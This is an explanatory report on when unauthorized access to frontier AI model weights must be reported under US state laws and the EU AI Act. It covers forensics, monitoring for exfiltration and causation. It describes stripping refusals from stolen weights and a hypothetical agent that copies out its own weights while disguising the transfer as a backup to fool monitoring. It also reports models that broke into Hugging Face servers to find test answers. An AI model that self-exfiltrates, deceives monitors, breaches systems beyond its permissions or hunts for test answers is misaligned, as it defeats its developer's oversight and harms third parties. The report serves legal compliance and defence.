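# Unauthorized Access to AI Model Weights as a Legally Reportable Incident

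## Model weights and the laws that require a report when they are breached

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained artificial intelligence (AI) model. Most companies that build the leading models keep the weights on their own servers and sell access over the internet, so customers use the models without receiving the weights. The weights can still get out if an intruder copies them, an employee takes them, or, in a scenario regulators now also consider, the model itself moves them.

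Until recently, a developer whose model weights were breached had to consider only general laws on hacking, privacy and securities. The European Union's AI Act added a reporting duty for the most capable models in August 2025, and California followed in January 2026. Similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. A developer can be subject to all four laws or only to the EU's.

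### Why a stolen copy is gone for good

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, consists of a short program and a very long list of numbers called weights. The program carries out a fixed sequence of multiplications and additions, and the weights are the numbers it multiplies by. Training starts from random weights. The training software has the model predict each next word in a passage of text, measures the error, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it. It repeats this over trillions of words. The final weights are the product of nearly everything the developer spent on chips, data and staff. California law defines a weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps determine how inputs become outputs, according to the unofficial copy of the statute in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

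The file is large but manageable. If a model has a trillion weights (developers of leading models rarely publish the number) and stores each in two bytes, the file is two terabytes. That fits on a portable drive, and a 10-gigabit-per-second network link can transfer it in just under half an hour.

A developer cannot revoke stolen model weights the way it can reset a stolen password. The copy runs on the thief's own or rented machines and never needs to contact the developer, so the developer cannot switch it off, update it or see what it is doing. The thief can also make more copies. A court can order a known holder to delete the file, but the order does not remove copies that nobody has located. The main exception is when the thief takes an encrypted file without the key and so cannot use it.

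The safeguards also do little to stop someone who holds the weights. Some, such as filters on requests and answers, staff who watch for suspicious accounts, and limits on who may sign up, are part of the developer's service and do not come with the file. Others are in the weights, because developers train their models to decline certain requests, such as help with making a nerve agent. Whoever holds the weights can remove these refusals by continuing the training with examples in which the model complies. This takes a tiny fraction of the original computing power because it changes only one behaviour, and it leaves the model's other abilities largely intact. Another technique finds the internal pattern that accompanies refusals and removes it from the weights without further training.

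Hobbyists routinely strip the refusals from models whose developers publish the weights, and post the altered versions online. No one has publicly demonstrated this on stolen weights of a leading closed model, but there is little reason to expect a different result. Keeping dangerous material out of the training data is a precaution that survives theft at least partly, because stripping the refusals will not bring out knowledge that the weights never held. The thief would have to train it in with their own data.

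Any damage from a theft may therefore come months later, where the developer can't see it. This timing fits poorly with the three state laws, which make a breach of weights reportable as such only if it results in death or bodily injury.

### The four regimes

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, with effect from 1 January 2026. It covers "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations (roughly, single additions or multiplications). The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. A model that took 9 × 10^25 operations in its first run and 2 × 10^25 in reinforcement learning is covered, because its total is 1.1 × 10^26. Anyone who has trained such a model, or has started to, is a frontier developer.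 A *large* frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year.

The California statute requires every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, to report incidents to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts Broad AI Safety Measure Mandating Standardized Disclosure and Transparency Practices* (2025), a law firm's summary, differs from the statute in describing incident reporting as a duty of large developers. Large developers, meaning those above the revenue threshold, do have further duties, including publishing a safety framework that covers how they secure unreleased weights.

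New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025 after negotiating changes with lawmakers, and signed the amendment containing those changes on 27 March 2026. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment adopted California's two thresholds. It replaced a size test based on computing power with the $500 million revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

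As amended, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York, and it exempts accredited universities in the state for academic research. California's SB 53 has no such territorial clause, and Morrison Foerster notes that it may therefore apply to developers outside California. The difference is probably small for a company that offers its model nationwide, but it could matter for an unreleased model that exists only on servers outside New York, which a thief might want. New York's reports go to a new office inside the Department of Financial Services.

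**Illinois.** Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) gives its effective date as 1 January 2027 and calls it the first state law to require independent safety audits. The thresholds are again 10^26 operations and $500 million. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, large developers must file a disclosure statement from 1 January 2027, but the safety framework and annual audits are not required until 1 January 2028. The section on incident reports sets no later date, so that duty should begin when the Act takes effect. Frontier developers must report incidents to both the Attorney General and the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security.

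Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes all three states as working from the same template, and a gap in that template appears in all three laws. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training, but the weight-breach clause protects the weights of a "frontier model", which the statutes define as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. Read literally, the clause does not cover weights stolen halfway through training. However, the statutes also refer to a person who has initiated the training of a frontier model, which makes little sense if a model becomes one only at the end of training. Reading the clause to cover models still in training seems to fit its purpose better, but the text does not settle the question.

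The penalty clauses in the New York and Illinois acts apply only to large frontier developers, so smaller frontier developers must report but face no fine under those acts for failing to.

The European Union's AI Act regulates "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", and presumes that a model is in this category if its training took more than 10^25 operations. This threshold is a tenth of the American one, and there is no revenue test. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, and a provider can contest the presumption for a model above it. Providers must report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and where appropriate to national authorities. Serious incidents include harm to people and serious harm to property or the environment.

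ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) lists three dates. The duties have applied to newly released models since 2 August 2025. The Commission has had the power to enforce them, for instance by demanding information or ordering a recall, since 2 August 2026. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, so a provider that loses the weights of an older model before then can argue that it does not yet have to report the loss.

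The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published on 10 July 2025, is voluntary. Companies that sign it can show compliance with the Act by following it, while others must show compliance in some other way. Its safety and security chapter commits signatories to protect weights from unauthorized access and to track and report serious incidents. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), this chapter is relevant only to providers of systemic-risk models.

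| Regime | Who is covered | In force since | Recipient of incident reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model above 10^26 operations; extra duties above $500 million annual revenue | 1 January 2026 | Cal OES |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Same thresholds; only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
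| Illinois SB 315 | Same thresholds | Takes effect 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and the Attorney General |
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations | 2 August 2025; enforcement since 2 August 2026; older models by 2 August 2027 | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
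| EU Code of Practice | Signatories; the safety and security chapter concerns only systemic-risk models | Published 10 July 2025 | AI Office |

### Who is publicly known to be covered

Companies seldom publish how much computing power they used, and California keeps no register of covered developers. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* counted two publicly known frontier developers as of 26 January 2026, OpenAI and xAI (the maker of the Grok models), and classed only OpenAI as a large frontier developer.

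That count is best read as a minimum. A developer above the threshold is bound whether or not outsiders know its figures, and more companies have very likely crossed 10^26 since January. The count of one large developer may also be too low, because the revenue test includes companies under common control. Elon Musk controls both xAI and SpaceX, whose revenue is far above $500 million, so xAI is probably large too. Legislators also seem to have had a wider group in mind. When the Illinois Senate Democrats presented SB 315, they gave ChatGPT and Claude as examples of the models concerned, and Claude's developer, Anthropic, is not among the Institute's two.

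This should get easier in 2027 for the biggest companies, because New York and Illinois will each publish a list of the large developers that have filed disclosure statements. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but they will not appear on either list.

For the EU, the public evidence is the list of the Code's signatories. On 9 September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, including the safety and security chapter. They include the American companies OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM, as well as Mistral AI of France and Cohere of Canada. The other 13, less well known as model developers, are Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs, Almawave, Domyn, Fastweb, Pleias, LINAGORA, Bria AI, Dweve, ServiceNow, WRITER, Open Hippo and AI Studio Delta. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. A Commission list from April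 2026 had 28 full signatories, but by September eight of them were no longer listed and one new company had been added.

A signature does not prove that a company has a systemic-risk model. Several of the 21 signatories are small firms that probably have none, so the safety chapter has no practical effect on them. xAI signed only that chapter, which is stronger evidence, since a company would hardly do so unless it expected the systemic-risk rules to apply to it. Absence from the list does not prove that a company has no such model either. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on it, and neither is Meta, which announced in 2025 that it would not sign but must still comply with the Act (Euronews, 2025).

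### The questions a developer has to answer

Once a developer suspects a breach and has established which regimes cover it, it has five questions to answer in order, because most of the answers depend on the previous one.

1. **What happened to the weights?** The state laws distinguish unauthorized access, modification and exfiltration (moving the data out without permission). An intruder who could have opened the file may not have copied it, and the logs may not show which it was.
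2. **Is the event reportable under each law?** The developer has to check each law separately. The same theft can be reportable in Brussels and not in Sacramento, or reportable nowhere until someone is hurt.
3. **When does the reporting period start?** California allows 15 days from discovery. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours, and the period can start once the developer has facts that support a reasonable belief that a reportable incident has occurred. It may therefore be running before the investigation is finished.
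4. **What other duties apply?** An intruder who reached the weights may also have reached customer records, or the loss may be large enough that investors have to hear of it. Those duties have their own tests and deadlines, and some can apply even where none of the AI laws does.
5. **What goes into the report, and who will see it?** The three states want the date, the reasons why the event qualifies and a short plain description. They exempt these reports from their public-records laws, but officials may pass them on to other parts of government, so a developer should not assume that the first recipient is the only reader.

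## Establishing whether weights were viewed, copied or altered

The state laws cover accessing, modifying or exfiltrating weights without authorization. The safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* treats exfiltration as "access or transfer". California's statute does not define access, modification or exfiltration, so an investigator has to start with what each means on a computer.

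Access means that someone's program has read some or all of the file. To read a file, a computer copies its bytes from storage into its own memory, so reading and copying are nearly the same act, and the important difference is where the bytes end up. If an intruder's program reads the weights on the developer's server but keeps no copy, the intruder has only accessed them. If the program also writes the bytes to a disk that the developer does not control, the intruder has exfiltrated them. Transfer is a slightly broader term that also covers moves within the company, such as when an employee moves the file from a locked-down store to an ordinary office laptop.

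Modification means changing the numbers in the weight file or replacing the file that the servers load. An intruder can modify weights without stealing them, and a thief who retrains a stolen copy leaves the developer's original unchanged.

The developer's own servers read the weights every time they load the model, so the records contain many legitimate reads. The investigator looks for reads by an unexpected account, from an unexpected machine or at an unusual time.

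### The evidence and its limits

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Storage access logs | Which account read which file, when, and how many bytes | Who was using the account; any reads while logging was off |
| Key-service logs | Which account asked to decrypt the weights | Later use of a key that a program already holds |
| Outgoing traffic records | How much data went where, and how fast | What the data was, if the sender encrypted it |
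| Checksums | Whether the file has changed since the last check | Whether anyone read or copied it |
| Canaries (hidden tripwires that send an alert when someone opens a file) | That someone opened the file | Opening on a machine with no internet connection |

Storage logs are the most direct evidence, but they expire, and several large cloud services do not record individual file reads unless the customer turns that feature on. According to a recital of the Code of Practice, companies should collect the relevant information beforehand because it "may be lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time they learn of an incident.

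When the stolen file is encrypted, key-service logs help establish whether the thief can open it. If traffic records show that the file left, and the key log is complete and shows no unexplained request, the thief probably can't. A single request can unlock the whole file, however, so the number of requests doesn't indicate the size of a theft. The Code asks signatories to encrypt unreleased weights, keep a registry of every device and location that stores them, and set alerts for copying to devices they do not manage. The registry may be the most useful of these after a breach, because without it a developer could rule out a theft from its main store and overlook an old copy on a research machine. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) similarly recommends searching for improperly stored weights.

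A checksum is a short number that a program computes from every byte of a file, so changing even one weight in a trillion gives a different checksum. RAND, an American research institute, recommends using checksums together with digital signatures. An intruder who can replace the weights may also be able to replace the checksum stored beside them, but cannot forge a signature without a secret key, which the developer can keep elsewhere. Legitimate retraining also changes the checksum, so the developer needs a record of its own versions. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* lists version monitoring among its controls for weights.

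A company can therefore have good evidence about one type of event, such as alteration, and poor evidence about another, such as copying. Hugging Face, which hosts models that anyone may download, had an intrusion in July 2026. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorized access to internal datasets and credentials, and separately "no evidence of tampering" with its public models. Viewing and copying matter little when weights are already public, so tampering is the main concern.

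A developer usually can't see what happens to a stolen copy of its weights, but a canary can send an alert when the copy is opened. NVIDIA's *Defending AI Model Files from Unauthorized Access with Canaries* proposes putting canaries in the model files. An alert is strong evidence that someone opened the file. A careful thief would open it offline, however, so the absence of an alert is only weak evidence that nobody did.

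### What a theft looks like in the network traffic

Suppose a hypothetical developer has a model with one trillion weights and stores each in one byte. The file is 1 terabyte (TB), or 8 trillion bits. Over a connection of 1 gigabit per second, a full copy takes:

8 × 10^12 bits ÷ 10^9 bits per second = 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours.

A transfer like this fills the connection for two hours, and a developer that watches its traffic at all should notice. A slower one is much harder to see. If 400 gigabytes (GB) leave over 72 hours, the average rate is:

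3.2 × 10^12 bits ÷ 259,200 seconds ≈ 12 megabits per second.

Copying 400 GB of weights over three days would use an average of about 12 Mbit/s. That is about 1.2% of a 1 Gbit/s connection, or roughly what two or three high-definition video streams use. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) write in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* that companies serving models often have hundreds of gigabytes a day flowing in and out of their data centers, so an extra 133 GB a day might not make the daily total look odd.

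The source and destination of outbound traffic are more informative than its volume. A storage server that holds weights normally sends them only to the developer's own machines, so even 12 megabits per second from that server to an unfamiliar outside address needs explaining. Copying is harder to detect on servers that answer customers, because they hold the weights and also routinely send data to outside addresses.

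Recent detection research concentrates on those servers, particularly on data hidden inside ordinary-looking answers. A language model picks each word partly at random, using random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. In the method of Rinberg and colleagues, a separate trusted server that has the seed repeats the calculation and checks whether the model would have given that answer. Small differences between chips are normal, but larger ones suggest interference. On a model with 30 billion weights, the check cut the share of traffic that could carry hidden data to under 0.5%. They estimate that, for a 1 TB model with about 1 TB of traffic a day, this would lengthen a theft from about a day to more than 200 days. That model is over 30 times larger than any they tested, so the figure may not carry over exactly. They also point out that software faults set off the same alarm,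 so an alarm is a reason to investigate but does not establish a theft.

They present this check as a way to move a developer from level 3 to level 4 on the scale in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Sella Nevo and colleagues. The report ranks defenses in five levels, from one that stops amateurs to one that might stop the top-priority operations of the most capable cyber institutions. Level 3 defends against criminal syndicates and insiders, and level 4 defends against most standard operations by leading cyber institutions.

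A test with a small chance of a false alarm will eventually raise one if it runs often enough. A newer paper, *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026), proposes a monitor that avoids this problem by keeping a running score of the evidence and raising an alarm when the score reaches 200. The mathematics guarantees that honest traffic has at most a 1-in-200 chance of ever reaching that score, however long the monitor runs. The researchers tested four models, with 1,000 simulated streams of 250 answers for each model and setting. When the interference ignored the seed, every stream set off the alarm, typically within 15 answers. When it took the seed into account, detection depended on the model and how fast the data leaked. No honest stream set off an alarm. An alarm from this monitor would therefore be strong evidence of interference, but the absence of one would not rule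 out a leak.

### Cases that the evidence may not settle

If the hypothetical developer finds those 400 GB in its traffic records, they could be 40% of the file, which won't run as it stands, or they could be the whole model in compressed form. Someone who rounds each weight so that it takes 3.2 bits instead of 8 can fit a complete copy in 400 GB, and models usually still work after rounding, if somewhat worse. A developer should therefore set its traffic alerts well below the size of the file. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) examines this kind of theft and suggests defenses including upload limits and forensic watermarks, which help a developer recognize its model if a copy surfaces. The storage logs may show whether the copy is complete. Rounding the whole model requires reading the whole file, so if the logs are complete and show that the intruder read only 40%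 of it, the copy is partial.

Public statements can add to this uncertainty. Fireworks AI, which runs models for more than 10,000 customers, had two intrusions in October 2026. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) quotes the company as saying the breach affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts. "Incomplete models" could mean parts of finished models or models still in training. Two Chinese-language reports translated the phrase differently, with 林's *警惕AI資安風險* (2026) referring to "incomplete" model weights and 杨's *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (2026) to "unfinished" ones.

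Often an intruder had permission to read the weights, but nobody can show that they did. If the logs cover the whole period and contain no such read, the developer can fairly conclude that nobody read that copy. If the logs have a gap, the developer can conclude only that the intruder could have read it. Whether that is enough to start a legal deadline is a separate question. The Fireworks incident shows the risk of concluding too early. The company discovered unauthorized use of internal credentials on 6 October, and according to 林 its first notice said it had detected no unauthorized access to customers' models or datasets. A month later, its list of affected data included both.

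A stolen login leads to the same uncertainty, and the thief's reads also appear under an employee's name, so the investigator has to compare network addresses, hours and volumes with that employee's habits. A stolen decryption key is useless without the encrypted file, but it can unlock a copy taken in an earlier incident. A developer whose key is stolen should therefore re-examine old incidents it had closed as harmless.

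An insider with valid access is even harder to catch from access logs, since every entry records an authorized person doing something their job allows. The theft is usually detected from the copy's destination, such as a personal drive or an unfamiliar cloud account. Written rules on what each role may do with the weights also help, because without them the insider can claim that the copy was part of the work.

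An employee can publish weights by accident, by making a storage folder public or uploading the wrong file, and strangers may download them without knowing that they shouldn't. To find out whether anyone did, the developer needs the download log for the time the weights were exposed. If the log is complete and shows no downloads, the weights were exposed but not accessed. A single full download means that a copy has left the developer's control. The Code classes accidental leakage as an insider threat.

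When a cloud host or a customer holds a copy of the weights, the developer's own logs don't show who accessed that copy. The developer has to rely on what the other company recorded and how soon it reports a breach. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports that in the second Fireworks intrusion, attackers hit a third-party cloud provider on 23 October and used it to reach Fireworks' development machines the next day. Notion, a Fireworks customer, said it learned on 6 November, 13 days after the attackers reached those machines, that they may have accessed its customers' data. A developer that keeps weights with a cloud host should probably have a contract that gives it access to the host's logs and sets a deadline for notice.

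Self-exfiltration leaves the same kinds of traces as a human theft, but the account used belongs to a process the model controls. The developer has to give the model's processes their own accounts, or the logs won't distinguish the model's actions from those of the engineers who run it. The seed check is of limited use against self-exfiltration because Rinberg and colleagues exclude the case where a model reveals its own weights as intended behavior.

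A model that acts outside its test environment has not necessarily moved its weights. OpenAI found that, in the July intrusion at Hugging Face, its models had gained internet access and broken into the servers in search of test answers. A model can do this while its weights stay on the developer's machines, because it only has to send commands to the other systems.

### Use or imitation of a model without its weights

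Most of what the press calls AI theft in 2026 involves no weights. In "LLMjacking", criminals steal the keys that let a customer send requests to a model, then run up the customer's bill or resell the access. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) describes one case, from research by Google and its security firm Mandiant, in which an attacker made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours and left the victim with nearly $1 million in charges. The attacker received only the model's output, and the weights stayed on the server. A victim can end this kind of theft by revoking the key.

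A report of a "stolen model" doesn't always mean that someone copied the weights. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (2026) quotes researchers at the security company Symantec on what "the stolen model" does, but the attackers in that scheme steal the use of someone else's model rather than the model itself. If the victim runs the model on its own server, an intruder who gets past the interface and into the machine may also be able to read the weights file. The developer should therefore check the storage logs even when the incident began as misuse of an interface.

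Distillation means training a new model on another model's answers. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that in September 2026 American agencies said six China-based AI firms had done this on a large scale with Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The new model may gain many of the original's abilities, which can be a serious loss to the developer, but its weights come from its own training and differ from the original's.

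Reconstructing weights from a model's responses is a borderline case of copying. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* cites 2024 work by Carlini and colleagues, who showed that someone can work out a model's approximate weights over time just by sending it requests. They recovered only a single layer, which is far from a working model, but someone who does this holds numbers close to the developer's own without having accessed the file. The storage logs would contain no trace of it, so the developer would have to find the evidence in its records of customers' requests.

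## Deciding whether a breach is reportable in California, New York and Illinois

Once the developer knows what happened to the weights, as far as the evidence allows, it has to decide whether the event was a "critical safety incident". California, New York and Illinois all require a report of such an incident, and their laws define the four kinds in the same words. The short names below do not appear in the statutes.

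1. Weights clause: someone accesses, modifies or exfiltrates the weights of a frontier model without authorization, and this "results in death or bodily injury".
2. Catastrophe clause: harm results when a "catastrophic risk" materializes. The statutes define that term, and it involves more than 50 casualties or more than $1 billion in property damage.
3. Loss-of-control clause: a loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
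4. Deception clause: a frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behavior, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

Only the deception clause can apply before anyone has suffered harm. If a person steals the weights and the developer knows of no victim, the theft is almost certainly not reportable under any of the three laws.

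Summaries of these laws often leave out the injury condition. MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI*, for example, lists unauthorized access to model weights as a reportable event without mentioning it, though a committee analysis from the California State Assembly does include it. New York's law is especially easy to get wrong because many law firm pages still describe the wider definition in the version signed in December 2025, which the amending bill S8828 (Chapter 96 of 2026) repealed. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, the page where developers file California reports, links to the bill but gives no examples of qualifying incidents, so developers have to work from the statute.

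### What counts as an injury under the weights clause

The injury condition is better read as applying to access, modification and exfiltration alike, because all three share one object, the model weights, and the condition comes after that object. A regulator might argue that it applies only to exfiltration, so that access without injury would be reportable, since American courts do sometimes attach a condition at the end of a list only to the last item. That reading is weak here, partly because it would have the odd result that unauthorized access is always reportable but theft is reportable only if someone is injured.

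California's act provides better evidence in its second definition of "critical safety incident", which is in the Labor Code's whistleblower protections. In AGORA's copy, that definition covers the weights of any foundation model (a general-purpose model of any size) and includes breaches that result in "damage to, or loss of, property". The legislature evidently knew how to include property loss but left it out of the reporting duty.

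The Labor Code definition mainly affects who counts as a "covered employee", meaning someone whose job includes managing the risk of such incidents. It does not require the company to report anything. A covered employee who learns of an unreported theft is legally protected in reporting it to the Attorney General if they have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken the AI law. Failing to report a theft that injured nobody does not by itself break that law.

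Injury to one person should be enough, because the weights clause sets no minimum number of victims, whereas the definition of catastrophic risk requires more than 50. The injury probably doesn't have to be severe. The weights clause requires only "bodily injury", while the same statutes use "serious injury" in the definition of catastrophic risk and "serious physical injury" in the rule for emergencies. A broken wrist or a minor chemical burn would qualify on that reading.

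Illness and psychological harm are less certain to count, because none of the three acts defines bodily injury. Some other American laws define it broadly. The federal statute on tampering with consumer products includes physical pain and illness, but a state court would not have to follow it. None of the acts' definitions restricts where the victim must be, so an injury in another country should count.

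### Theft without a known injury under the other clauses

The catastrophe clause depends on a long definition. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model will materially contribute to mass harm. That harm must either kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause property damage and losses above $1 billion. It must come from a single incident in which a frontier model does one of the following:

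- provides expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

An attack that killed 30 people and seriously injured 25 would probably meet the threshold, because the combined total is 55. Ten unconnected thefts of $200 million each would not, because no single incident exceeds $1 billion.

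The definition also excludes risks from information that anyone can find in substantially similar form outside a foundation model. A developer can therefore point to a textbook, but not to a rival's chatbot that gives the same answer. It also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and harm that a model causes in combination with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in the value of a company's shares does not count as property damage.

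The clause seems to cover only mass harm, because the risk is by definition a risk of mass harm and materializes only when that harm happens. Someone could argue that it covers any harm, however small, from a risk that might have killed 51 people. On that reading, a failed attack with a stolen model that injured two people would qualify.

When a person steals the weights, the theft itself does not count as the billion-dollar loss, because the incident must involve a frontier model doing one of the things on the list, and the stolen model did nothing. There is a stronger argument that the theft counts if a model carried it out, since "property" includes intangible property in all three acts and the developer of a leading model might well value its weights at more than $1 billion. But the developer would still have its own copy and would have lost only exclusive possession of the weights. Much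 of that loss would show up as a lower company valuation, which the statutes exclude, though lost sales might count. No court has decided these questions.

The thief's later use of the copy could satisfy the catastrophe clause, although ordinary crime mostly wouldn't. If the thief directs the stolen model through a ransomware attack step by step, the item on unsupervised cyberattacks doesn't apply because a human is overseeing the attack. That item would cover an attack by the model acting as an autonomous agent if that single incident caused more than $1 billion in damage.

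None of the acts defines "loss of control". People who work on AI safety usually mean that a model acts outside the direction of those responsible for it, but a developer also loses control in another sense when a stranger gets a copy of its model. The distinction matters little for a theft not known to have hurt anyone, because the loss-of-control clause requires death or bodily injury under either meaning. The clause is more useful when no weights were taken, such as when a model injures someone while ignoring its operator's instructions.

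The deception clause requires no injury, but the model itself must deceive its developer. A burglar with a forged badge doesn't satisfy the clause, and neither does an employee who lies about a file transfer. The case is harder if a thief uses the developer's own model to write phishing emails to the developer's staff, because the model would then be helping to deceive its developer, though on a person's orders.

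### Self-exfiltration

The weights clause does not specify who must exfiltrate the weights, so it covers a model that copies out its own weights without permission. The clause still requires an injury, so the deception clause is the most likely basis for a report before anyone is hurt.

Suppose an AI agent that maintains a developer's storage servers sends the weights to an outside machine and labels the transfer a routine backup so that the monitoring software ignores it. The agent has used deception to subvert monitoring, and if this happened in ordinary work, the exception for evaluations doesn't apply. The developer would still have to judge whether the episode demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. I expect most such episodes would, because evading the developer's control is one of the three kinds of conduct in the definition of catastrophic risk, although the definition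 also requires a risk of mass harm.

The result can change if the agent is open about it. If someone gave the agent's account too many permissions and it copied the file, leaving an accurate log entry, there was no deception and the clause doesn't apply, even though a copy of the model is outside the company in both cases.

The exception for evaluations covers only those "designed to elicit this behavior". A company that tests whether its model will deceive its overseers doesn't have to report any deception the test elicits. If the company was testing hacking skill and the model misled the monitoring system during the test, the exception is a poor fit because the test wasn't designed to elicit deception.

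Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that SB 53 did not cover the July intrusion by OpenAI's models at Hugging Face, and that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, considers this a mistake. The gap follows from the law's definitions. Nobody has reported an injury or a billion-dollar loss from the intrusion, and the deception clause protects the developer's own controls, not those of a third party such as Hugging Face. The clause could have applied only if the models had also deceived OpenAI.

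In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to amend the law. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company wants developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. This would address models that break into other companies, but it would not make the theft of weights by a person reportable.

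### Linking an injury to a stolen copy

"Results in" requires the developer to establish that the model involved in the injury came from the breach and that the model helped cause the injury.

Identifying the model is easiest when investigators have the file. If police seize a suspect's computer and find weights on it, the developer can compare them with its own. Retraining a model to remove its refusals changes the weights only slightly, so an altered copy remains far closer to the original than a separately trained model. A match almost conclusively identifies the model, but it may not establish which breach the copy came from if the developer has had more than one or has given copies to cloud hosts. The model version or a watermark can help narrow this down.

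Investigators often will not have a file to examine. If a website sells access to what seems to be the stolen model, the developer can send it test questions and compare the answers with its own model's. If investigators have only the text that an attacker received, the developer should first search the records of its ordinary service for that conversation. A match would mean that the attacker was a customer and that the theft probably had nothing to do with the injury. The absence of a match is weak evidence of a stolen copy, because the attacker may have used another company's model.

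The acts don't specify how much the model must have contributed to the harm. In *Burrage v. United States* (2014), the US Supreme Court interpreted "results from" in a federal drug law as normally requiring that the harm would not have happened without the act. In injury lawsuits, California courts generally ask whether the conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm. Neither rule determines what "results in" means in an AI reporting law.

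The definition of catastrophic risk uses the looser phrase "materially contribute", and its absence from the weights clause suggests that the drafters wanted a tighter connection there. But SB 53 also directs courts to interpret it liberally to carry out its purposes, which favors a looser reading. New York's text and the operative sections of the Illinois act contain no such instruction. I think a developer should report if the copy helped an attacker do something they probably couldn't have done without it, such as fix a failed step in making a poison. The case for reporting is weak if the copy only corrected the spelling in a threatening letter, because the injury would have happened anyway.

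A developer could also argue that the breach didn't cause the injury because the thief, or someone who bought the copy from the thief, caused it by committing a separate crime. In negligence cases, an independent crime can break the chain of causation if it was not foreseeable. Applying that rule strictly here would mean the weights clause covered very few injuries, since most injuries from stolen weights would come from deliberate misuse. New York's act expressly preserves a large developer's right to argue that another person or factor may be responsible for the harm. That provision doesn't change the definition, and nothing in the other two acts prevents a developer from making the same argument.

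The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), a draft from May, provided that the original trainer was not the "frontier developer" when an unaffiliated person created a modified version. The enacted act omits this provision, which a developer could have used to argue that it did not have to report injuries from a thief's altered copy. That argument would have been doubtful anyway, because the weights clause concerns the breach of the original weights, whatever someone did to the copy afterwards.

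Changes to the weights on the developer's own servers should be easier to trace. Suppose an intruder, without taking a copy, alters a model so that it gives wrong drug doses, and a patient is harmed. The developer has the altered file, an earlier version to compare it with and, usually, a record of the conversation with the model.

In New York and Illinois, a reasonable belief that a breach occurred is enough for a developer to report it. California's law uses the word "discovering", which could require more certainty.

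### Differences between the three laws

Davis Wright Tremaine calls the three definitions of catastrophic risk virtually identical, and the texts support this. The thresholds and exclusions are the same, as are the definitions of "model weight" and "property". The laws differ in other definitions and in a few related provisions.

| Provision | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
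|---|---|---|---|
| "Frontier developer" | Has trained, or started to train, a frontier model, and has used or intends to use the threshold amount of computing power | Same as California | Trains, or starts to train, a frontier model with the threshold amount; no mention of intention |
| "Artificial intelligence model" | Has a definition | Same as California | No definition of the full phrase; borrows one for "artificial intelligence" from another Illinois law |
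| "Person" | No definition in the AI chapter | Individuals, companies and other nongovernmental groups | Same as New York |
| "Deploy" | Excludes giving a third party access mainly to develop or evaluate the model | Same as California | Also excludes access mainly for research |
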